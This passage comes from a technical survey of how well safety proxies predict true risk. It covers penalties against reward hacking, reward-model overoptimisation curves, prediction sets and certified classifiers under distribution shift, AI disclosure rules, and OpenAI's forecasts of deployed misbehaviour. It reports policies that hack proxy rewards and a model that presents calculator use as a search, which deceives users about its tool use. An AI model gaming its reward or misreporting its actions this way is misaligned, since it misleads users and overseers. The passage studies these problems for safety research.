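| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, the penalised policy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 21%, and a KL penalty on visited situations did slightly better than $\chi^2$. Penalties on actions gave almost no improvement over the base policy in either task.

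These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by looking at the true reward. A developer couldn't do that, and the choice matters. In the traffic task, the best strength gave −1.15. Half that strength gave a median of −1.35, but the standard deviation between runs was 30, so some runs still ended in severe hacking. A quarter of the best strength gave −54. Erring towards a strong penalty was much safer. The strength that the theorem prescribes for a proxy with almost no correlation gave −1.85, still better than the base policy.

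The language-model result needs more caution because nobody measured the true reward. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the larger model because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can keep a policy from raising the smaller model's score while lowering the larger model's, but not whether people would be better off.

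As a second check, the language model GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' replies with the base model's. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the trained model won 52% to 54% of comparisons in each of the five runs. With the usual KL penalty, the win rate in one run fell to 12%.

### What a developer would have to measure

To report $r$, a developer needs true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suggest calculating the correlation in such a sample with a standard confidence interval. If the measured correlation is 0.8, the 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.86 with 100 cases and 0.78 to 0.82 with 1,000. These intervals assume that the cases are independent, but successive steps of one episode are not. With $r=0.72$, the guaranteed gain in the first example above drops from 0.25 to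 0.21.

The developer can estimate $\chi^2$ by training a classifier to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The classifier's output gives the ratio of the two policies' frequencies for each situation and action. Rare behaviours with very high ratios make the estimate unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues drop the highest and lowest 1% of values during training. This is reasonable for stabilising training but unsuitable for a report. In the earlier example, a behaviour that rose to 1 step in 100 added 0.98 to $\chi^2$, and trimming could remove all of that.

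With both measurements, the mismatch term is estimated. Without any true rewards, $r$ is an assumption and so is the bound.

Even an accurate $r$ describes only the base policy's behaviour. Suppose the base policy takes an action once in 10,000 steps that gets a proxy reward one standard deviation above average and a true reward ten below. This changes $r$ by less than 0.01, and a random sample of 1,000 steps would miss it about 90% of the time. A policy that learned to take only this action would gain one standard deviation of proxy reward and lose ten of true reward. The theorem still holds, because with $r=0.8$, $\chi^2$ is 9,999 and the bound allows a loss of about 74 standard deviations. But a developer who reported only the high correlation would have given no warning of such a loss.

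A developer who can score the base policy's behaviour by its true reward can often score the new policy's the same way. Measuring the gain directly is usually better evidence than the bound. The bound is more useful when true outcomes are slow or dangerous to observe, as with an insulin policy that has run only in simulation.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

ORPO trusts one proxy and penalises distance from the base policy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for that worst case exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

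$$G\;\ge\;r\,\tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde G^2}.$$

In the two examples with $r=0.8$ and a proxy gain of 0.5, the newer formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.25 to 0.40 but barely changes the possible loss, from 0.125 to 0.120. Both bounds are zero at the same point, where $\tilde G=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The newer formula can therefore change the size of a guaranteed gain or possible loss, but it never turns a possible loss into a guaranteed gain.

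Liu and colleagues reran four of the simulated tasks and the language-model task with their method, Max-Min. The table gives true rewards for the simulated tasks. The last column gives the true gain, in standard deviations, of Max-Min's policy under the worst reward consistent with the assumed $r$.

| Environment | Assumed r | Base policy | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst-case gain of Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
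| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.4 |

On the true reward, Max-Min beat the base policy every time, though ORPO did better in the traffic, tomato and language-model tasks. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Max-Min's advantage is in the worst case. For the traffic task at $r=0.3$, the worst-case loss was 268 standard deviations with Max-Min and about 51,000 with a comparable ORPO policy.

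None of the worst-case figures in the table guarantees an improvement, and the traffic and pandemic figures are so low that they are almost useless to a developer. They also show that training fell short of its own objective, since keeping the base policy would have scored zero. Either the optimiser or its estimates of $\chi^2$ were inaccurate. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's classifier had been trained too little, so ORPO's policies sometimes entered situations absent from the base policy's records. No correlation limits the true reward in those situations, and the worst-case figures exclude them.

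The result depends heavily on the assumed $r$. For the same traffic policy, the worst-case loss is 2,795 standard deviations if $r$ is 0.1 and 22 if $r$ is 0.9. Liu and colleagues criticise ORPO for using the hidden true reward to choose its penalty. They instead try several values of $r$ and keep the policy with the best worst-case result, which doesn't require the true reward but doesn't reveal the real correlation either. They acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose $r$ when it is unknown.

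A variant of Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time, and finds the weights under which the policy performs worst. Developers can use these weights to identify the parts of the proxy that the policy could exploit. The variant is less robust when the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

### Over-optimisation curves

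The practice of using a large reward model in place of the true reward comes from earlier work at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judges would have had to provide too many labels, so the researchers had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of replies instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

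They optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

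The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it accurately predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

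A falling gold score means that the relationship between the proxy and gold scores changes for the replies that optimisation finds. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing replies with higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy suggested.

In these experiments, the gold score at any given KL distance from the original model was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL distance can't be used to compare over-optimisation across methods.

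The curves can predict the mismatch only if gold scores are available to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Later work has extended the curves but still needs gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's replies as the gold score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for the true reward lost by training on a proxy instead of the gold reward, but the formula takes the gold reward as an input.

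Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to optimise. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from the original and the proxy comes from $M$ comparisons, the true gain is at most

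$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

They tested the relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If $p$ is close to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a third. The theorem lets a developer set a limit on optimisation from the amount of data, which the developer knows. But it caps the possible benefit, and a policy within the cap could still do harm.

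### A geometric stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is represented by a direction in which its expected value increases.

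If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to turn and move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each further face forces another turn away from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as optimisation continues.

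This gives a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the true reward lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy. Training must stop when its direction has turned more than $90^\circ-\theta$ from the proxy's (53 degrees if $\theta$ is 37 degrees). Up to that point, no true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy can have decreased, but beyond it some possible true reward would start to fall. The blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces the paper, acknowledges that stopping early can give up a lot of reward and that the quantities involved take a lot of computation. It recommends the rule for cases where avoiding a decline matters much more than performance.

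Readers of the post disputed whether the angle captures the real problem. John Wentworth argued that proxies fail because they stop tracking the goal in new conditions, even if they approximated it well before. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer tracked the goal. A co-author of the paper replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that nobody visits at first. Two rewards that agree only on ordinary snake-catching would therefore have a large angle between them.

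The reply is correct, but it shifts the difficulty to measurement. A developer can estimate Laidlaw and colleagues' $r$ from ordinary behaviour, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the policy moves away from that behaviour. A bound on the angle would hold everywhere, but the developer would have to know what the true reward would be in situations that have never occurred to establish it.

Another reader expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In a video game where the proxy rewards moving right, the first improvements also make the character more likely to fall into a pit. If a reward for falling into pits were among the possible true rewards, training would have to stop before the character learned to jump. A third reader answered that a tight enough bound on the angle would exclude such a perverse reward, but said that how to obtain that bound was "a pretty big question".

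## Experiments that test prediction sets and certified classifiers outside their assumptions

The guarantees for prediction sets and certified classifiers depend on conditions that developers can rarely check in live use. Researchers can deliberately break those conditions using data with known correct answers. They can then compare the measured failure rate with the rate guaranteed when the conditions hold (10% for prediction sets with a 90% target) and with the highest rate the theorem allows once its mismatch term is added.

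### Data that drift over time

Barber and colleagues predicted the flow of electricity between two Australian states from prices and demand recorded every half hour from 1996 to 1999. Ordinary prediction intervals failed 14.8% of the time instead of the target 10%, mainly in the middle of the period, when the flow was noisier. Giving each past case 1% less weight than the next cut the failure rate to 11.0%. As a control, the researchers shuffled the same records, which makes them exchangeable, and the ordinary method then failed 10.1% of the time, so drift explains almost all of the excess.

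When the researchers also gave recent data more weight in fitting the prediction model, the fix produced a failure rate of 10.7% with intervals 7% narrower than the ordinary ones.

Barber and colleagues don't give a value for the mismatch term on these data, and nobody knows the distances needed to calculate it. In their simulations, they chose the distributions, so the theorem's limits can be compared with measured failure rates. In one simulation, an outcome depends on four inputs, and the strength of each input's effect changes gradually over 2,000 steps. Each step moves the distribution by a total variation distance of about 0.0005. For the weighted method, the coverage theorem allows a failure rate of up to about 20%, and the measured rate was 11.2%. For the ordinary method, it allows up to about 47% on average over the run, and the measured rate was 16.2%. The mismatch term ranked the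 two methods correctly, but it overstated the rise in failures about eightfold for the weighted method and sixfold for the ordinary one.

An abrupt difference between calibration and test data was harder to correct. In another experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted how the Democratic vote in each US county changed between 2016 and 2020. They calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested on the other 1,957, as a forecaster on election night extrapolates from the places that report first. The ordinary method failed in 25.7% of test counties. Giving more weight to counties with similar demographics reduced this to 18.0%, and weighting the prediction model as well reduced it to 16.0%. The weighting relies on demographically similar counties shifting their votes in similar ways. This was partly true, but no mismatch term indicated that the failure rate would still be at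 least 1.6 times the promised 10%.

### From school mathematics to graduate science

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of a shift and compared the resulting bound with measured failures. The method uses prediction sets to save computation when training a language model. The model answers each question several times, and the set contains its most frequent answers. The model stops generating answers once the set shrinks to one.

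The researchers calibrated the prediction sets on 200 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with a promised failure rate of 12%, then tested them on harder mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their theorem adds the total variation distance to the promised rate, plus half a percentage point for the size of the calibration sample. They estimated the distance at 0.29 for the science questions, so the theorem's upper limit on the failure rate was 41.5%. The measured rate was 29.6%. Across the harder tests, the increase in the failure rate was 60% to 72% of the maximum increase the theorem allows.

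The distance behind this apparently successful prediction is an estimate based on three features: how often the model solves the questions, how much its responses vary in length, and how many words the questions share with the calibration questions. Two sets of questions can match on all three and still differ in other ways, so the estimate may be too low, and then the ceiling isn't guaranteed. Computing the first feature also requires the correct answers, and a developer who had those could measure the failure rate directly.

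Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Fayyazi and colleagues state that the original model finds the right answer to fewer than half of the GPQA-Diamond questions in 32 attempts, and that this share limits how often the sets can succeed. Training on school mathematics would then have to raise the share by more than 20 points to allow a success rate of 70.4%. For GSM8K, another table lists the promised failure rate at the same stage of training as 16%, not 12%. The results are reasonable evidence that failures increase with estimated distance, but weak evidence about how tight the bound is.

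### Distances that rank shifts

A distance can be useful without giving a tight bound if it shows which shifts are worse. Xu and colleagues tested this on six datasets: aircraft wing noise, traffic speeds in three road networks in California and Washington State, and flu cases in US states and Japanese prefectures. For each dataset, they compared several distances with the measured coverage gap, averaged over promised failure rates from 10% to 90%. The rank correlation with the gap, which is 1 when both measures put the shifts in the same order, was between 0.57 and 0.90 for the Wasserstein distance and between 0.37 and 0.88 for total variation. The Wasserstein distance had the higher correlation on five of the six datasets.

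Total variation distance ranks shifts less well than Wasserstein distance because it does not account for where two distributions differ. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with calibration scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and two shifted versions. In the first, the scores differ only above 0.9, and the total variation distance is 0.05. In the second, extra very low scores raise the success rate at almost every threshold, but the distance is only 0.04. At a threshold of 0.9, the first shift leaves the success rate unchanged, while the second changes it by 4 points. The Wasserstein distance is about 15 times larger for the second shift.

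Xu and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between scores from different sources, and the average coverage gap fell to 3.2 points. The gap counts success rates above the target as well as below it, so it measures accuracy and not safety alone. A cautious alternative designed for the worst possible mixture of sources met its guarantee, but the new method's prediction sets were 37% smaller on average.

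The strength of the penalty varied between datasets and between promised rates, and a developer who doesn't know what data to expect would have to choose it in advance. Correcting only for a change in the inputs, by reweighting the calibration cases to match the new inputs, could also make coverage worse. This happened on the Seattle traffic data because the change in inputs had been partly offsetting a change in how traffic speed depended on them.

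### Hostile orderings of medical and mathematical questions

The hospital method from Khosravi and Huo withholds answers until there is evidence that a confidence threshold is safe. The 480 replayed streams without a breach came from eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Failure rates among released answers were often well below the limit. On GSM8K, for example, the measured rate was 2.6% against a limit of 5%, with about 760 answers released.

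A competing method based on the weighted approach of Barber and colleagues broke the limit in 142 of the 480 streams. This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem, which guarantees coverage only on average over possible samples.

Khosravi and Huo also ran live tests in which the language model learned from its own correct answers between rounds. They recorded no breach in 100 streams, with limits between 15% and 40%. They then sorted questions by the model's confidence and rearranged them into 16 hostile orderings that might defeat a method that learns from early cases. There was no breach in 160 streams, but in 9 of the 16 orderings the method released no answers. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the method as "non-refusing" in every setting.

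Withholding answers also lowers the reported average. The mean failure rate over the 16 orderings was 3.2%, but this counts the nine orderings with no released answers as zero. Over the other seven, the mean was about 7.3%. The method met its guarantee by withholding answers, which made it less useful. That is the right choice when wrong answers are dangerous, but a hospital would need to know how often to expect it.

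### The cost of making a classifier certifiable

For classifiers, the comparison has to cover both adversarial training and certified training. Adversarial training trains a model to resist the attacks that developers try. Certified training, which includes interval bound propagation, trains it to give answers that a program can prove stable. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared the two on the same threat models, using the $\ell_2$ norm and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately.

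Certified training usually gave worse results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best certified model's error rate was up to 25 percentage points higher on unaltered images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On the harder Tiny ImageNet, the differences reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the best certified model made fewer errors under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

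De Bartolomeis and colleagues also tested a narrower threat model, in which an attacker may move an input only along a few fixed directions. A program can then search each direction and find the robust error exactly. This partly answers the objection that a stronger attack might break the adversarially trained model while the certificate would still hold. On artificial data, where the two classes lie on spheres of different sizes, certified training had a robust error up to 45 percentage points higher than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the difference was up to 5 points.

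They link the difference between the two kinds of training to the approximations that make the proofs possible. Many units in a neural network switch on when their input is positive. If a permitted change could make that input either positive or negative, the proof has to cover outputs that the real network can't produce. The difference grew when the permitted changes were larger, when they pointed more directly towards the other class, and when the classes were closer together.

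A certificate therefore doesn't identify the model with the lowest true risk. In most of these tests, the model with the best proof failed more often than other models, both under the strongest attacks available and on ordinary images.

### When the attacker uses another norm

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the trade-off with an image classifier called HyCAS, which limits how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs and adds random noise inside the network. They certified robustness in the $\ell_2$ norm but tested attacks in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They report improving on earlier methods by up to 7.3 points in certified accuracy (on chest X-rays) and up to 3.1 points in accuracy under attack (on images of skin lesions).

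The certificate guarantees little against such attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes each one by 8 of the 255 brightness levels, a common test, can move the image by 1.74 in the $\ell_2$ norm. HyCAS is correct and certified on at most 23.4% of images at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at a radius of 2, so the certificates can't rule out a successful attack on more than three quarters of images. For the larger images in ImageNet, the same attack can move an image by about 12, and the largest radius reported is 2. Any resistance beyond what the certificates guarantee has to be measured.

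HyCAS's certified gains also need checking. For ordinary randomized smoothing on ImageNet, Dhar and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 36.8% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at a radius of 1, but Cohen and colleagues originally reported 37% at a radius of 1. Dhar and colleagues appear to have listed the older results at half their true radius. With the original figure, HyCAS's lead over smoothing at a radius of 1 is about 4 points instead of 41.

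The main text's proof also has a gap. It shows that one block of the network can at most double the distance between two inputs, then assumes the same limit for a whole stack of blocks. These factors normally multiply, so ten blocks could increase the distance up to 1,024-fold. Without a further argument, the certified radii for the full network could be far too large. A mismatch term marked "computed" can therefore be wrong if the proof behind it is flawed.

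### Promised and measured failure rates

The table puts the results on one scale where possible. The fourth column is the measured failure rate unless it states otherwise.

| Test | Promised failure rate | Ceiling with mismatch term | Measured | Did the term predict the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barber and colleagues, simulated drift, ordinary | 10% | 47% (computed) | 16.2% | Overstated sixfold |
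| Same, weighted | 10% | 20% (computed) | 11.2% | Overstated eightfold |
| Electricity, ordinary | 10% | No figure | 14.8% | No |
| Electricity, weighted | 10% | No figure | 11.0% | No |
| County votes, ordinary | 10% | No figure | 25.7% | No |
| County votes, weighted | 10% | No figure | 18.0% | No |
| Fayyazi and colleagues, school mathematics (no shift) | 12% | 12.5% | 12.1% | Yes |
| Algebra | 12% | 18.5% (estimated) | 16.4% | Overstated by about half |
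| Competition mathematics | 12% | 27.5% (estimated) | 23.2% | Overstated by about 40% |
| Graduate science | 12% | 41.5% (estimated) | 29.6% | Overstated by about 70% |
| Xu and colleagues, six datasets | 10% to 90% | No figure | 3.2 points from target on average | Ranked the shifts, with varying success |
| Khosravi and Huo, replayed GSM8K | 5% | Above 5%, by a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate | 2.6% | No rise occurred |
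| Same method, hostile orderings | Several limits | No figure | No breach, but no answers in 9 of 16 orderings | No |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | A proved limit on errors under small changes | No figure for the comparison | Up to 15 points more errors under attack than adversarial training | No |
| Dhar and colleagues, attack in another norm | Stable answers within an $\ell_2$ radius | Over 76% on CIFAR-10 for changes of 8 levels | Up to 3.1 points better than earlier defences, on skin images | No |

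Whenever the mismatch term had a value, the measured failure rate stayed below the bound. The terms were pessimistic by 40% to 70% where researchers estimated the distance, and by a factor of six to eight where it followed from a known simulation. An estimate that is too low also makes a bound look tight, so the smaller overstatement doesn't mean that estimating is better. The guarantees were almost exact without a shift, so the pessimism comes from the mismatch term, which has to cover every possible shift of a given size.

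When the conditions failed in real data, there was usually no upper bound to compare with the result. The failure rate exceeded the promised rate by amounts ranging from 1 percentage point, for weighted intervals on the electricity data, to nearly 16 points, for ordinary intervals on the county votes. Both methods came with the same theorem and the same promised rate, so a developer who saw only those could not have told the two cases apart.

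### The experimenter chooses the shift

These tests can't establish how pessimistic a bound will be in the next test. For the graduate science questions, the ceiling was about 12 points above the measured failure rate, but another test at the same distance could remove that margin. Suppose someone replaced 29% of the school mathematics questions, choosing only ones whose sets contained the right answer, with questions the model could never answer. The failure rate would rise from 12.1% to 41.1%, almost exactly the ceiling. An attacker would make changes of this kind, and so might users who bring a system mainly the problems they can't solve themselves.

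The shifts in these studies are milder or more artificial than those a deployed system could face. Xu and colleagues built their test sets from random mixtures of the sources used in training, so the tests contained no new source. For the wing-noise data, they created the shift by sorting the records by frequency and altering the outcomes with random numbers. Khosravi and Huo's hostile orderings contain the same questions as the ordinary ones. Both classifier studies limit the size of attacks, as measured by a norm, so their results don't apply to a sticker on a road sign or a photograph taken in fog.

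A study can run many trials and still cover few shifts. The 160 hostile streams are ten repetitions of each of 16 orderings, built from only two sets of questions, so they are not independent samples of future use. If they were, the absence of any breach would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of future streams would break the limit. If we instead count each ordering as one sample, and include only the seven in which the method released answers, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 35%. Even that figure assumes that future streams will resemble the orderings the researchers chose.

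## What rules require AI developers to disclose and what they publish

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release and publish the results in reports called system cards. Most safety figures in these reports are surrogates, such as a score on biology questions, the share of simulated tasks in which a model deceives its user, or the success rate of known jailbreaks. Developers can also disclose what they know about the gap between these tests and real use, and several laws and codes now regulate parts of that disclosure.

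### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. A Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil these duties. The experts who led its drafting call it a voluntary tool in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and they assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

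The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires companies that sign it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" from each systemic risk (Measure 3.4). That is almost word for word the definition of the true risk. But the estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of the examples is the single word "moderate".

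To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a developer sorts models into tiers (Measure 4.1). The tiers must be measurable and depend mainly on what a model is capable of, so they rest on a surrogate. The developer must then add a "safety margin" that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
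- the assessment itself, for example if the tests failed to draw out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example if users get around them.

This margin is the closest thing to a mismatch term in any of the rules. Suppose a tier begins at 60 points on some test and a model scores 50. The developer could call the 10-point difference its margin. If better prompting had raised earlier models' scores by 15 points, that margin would be too small. The Code tells developers to consider this problem, but one that has never measured the effect of better prompting can still choose a margin by judgement and call it appropriate.

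Before release, the developer must write a report that justifies its decision, including "details of the safety margins incorporated" (Measure 7.2). The report must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would fail. Measure 7.3 also requires "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used", all relevant test results, a description of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer that followed these measures conscientiously would disclose which of its mismatch terms it had assumed, but would not have to give a value for any mismatch term.

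The Code calls the relationship between a surrogate and real use "external validity". Tests have external validity if their results can be "used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. This documentation can help identify a gap between test results and real behaviour, but it doesn't limit how large the gap could be. The Code also mentions techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which would include the proofs in earlier sections if those proofs applied to the models the Code covers. It lists these techniques as one example of a possible safeguard, so developers don't have to use them.

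The European AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require (Measure 7.7). Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards (Measure 10.2). A margin that doesn't appear in a public system card may still appear in the report the regulator receives.

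### High-risk systems, state laws and the White House accord

The AI Act requires numbers for a different group of products, high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use (Article 15). Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect them. For example, a developer might declare that its software ranks 92% of test applications correctly and is less reliable for applicants with foreign qualifications. The Act requires the accuracy figure, but its wording doesn't require the developer to say how far accuracy falls under this distribution shift.

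These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. When the largest of these companies release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe a format for the results or require an error margin. It prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That prohibition might cover a developer that published a reassuring test score while knowing that the test greatly understated the danger, but it would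 give developers no reason to measure a gap whose size they didn't know.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law as amended and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also lets developers decide whether to report the size of any mismatch between a safety surrogate and the true risk.

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Their commitments at the federal level are voluntary. The standards will largely determine what the auditors check. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without checking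 whether the tests predict harm.

None of these laws, codes and accords requires developers to quantify the gap between a safety surrogate and the true risk. The European Code comes closest, because it requires them to set a margin and explain it.

### Forecast and observed failure rates

A developer can measure part of the mismatch by predicting how often a model will misbehave, releasing it, and counting. OpenAI has done this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

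1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model judge whether the reply belongs to any of 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies in each category is the forecast.
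4. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the observed rates. It made them with software it had updated after the model's release, so the test was blind, but the forecasts were not on record before launch. For two earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

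Williams and colleagues express each error as a factor, so forecasts of 5 and 20 per 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of two if the observed rate is 10. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

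The European Code says a safety margin should reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and these errors are a record of that accuracy. A margin based on the median error would have raised the ceiling for calculator hacking from 1.7 to only about 2.6 per 100,000. A better margin can be set using the ranking argument from conformal prediction. In all 20 categories, the observed rate was at most 21 times the forecast. If the next category were exchangeable with these, the chance that its observed rate exceeded 21 times its forecast would be at most 1 in 21, or about 5%. A forecast of 1 per 100,000 would then have a ceiling of 21 per 100,000.

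Exchangeability is doubtful because categories in the same release can share a cause of error, and later models run on different software for different users. The ceiling would still be an estimated mismatch term for a real product, calculated from figures the developer has already published.

The study also compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first assumes that each category will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second extrapolates from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. The second method covers only the nine categories of disallowed content. The table shows how often the simulation was more accurate than each method for GPT-5.4.

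| Compared with | All categories | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Across all 20 categories, the simulation scored no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful where behaviour did change, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Over several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of large changes in real use in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Results on challenging prompts, which OpenAI reports in its system cards, did so in 7 of 13, little better than chance.

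### Where the forecast errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated two causes of error, the simulation and the change in what people ask. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use, so any remaining difference from the observed rates came from the simulation. To isolate the effect of the change in what people ask, they compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's period of use. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without those errors, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

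That second factor measures the distribution shift between successive releases of one product, a term that most of the theorems above only assume. A new feature that attracted different users could produce a much larger shift, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a change.

The comparison leaves out three other parts of the gap. The same judge scores the replies before and after release, so if it misses half of all deceptive replies both times, the forecast can match the observed rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. The count also ignores severity. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

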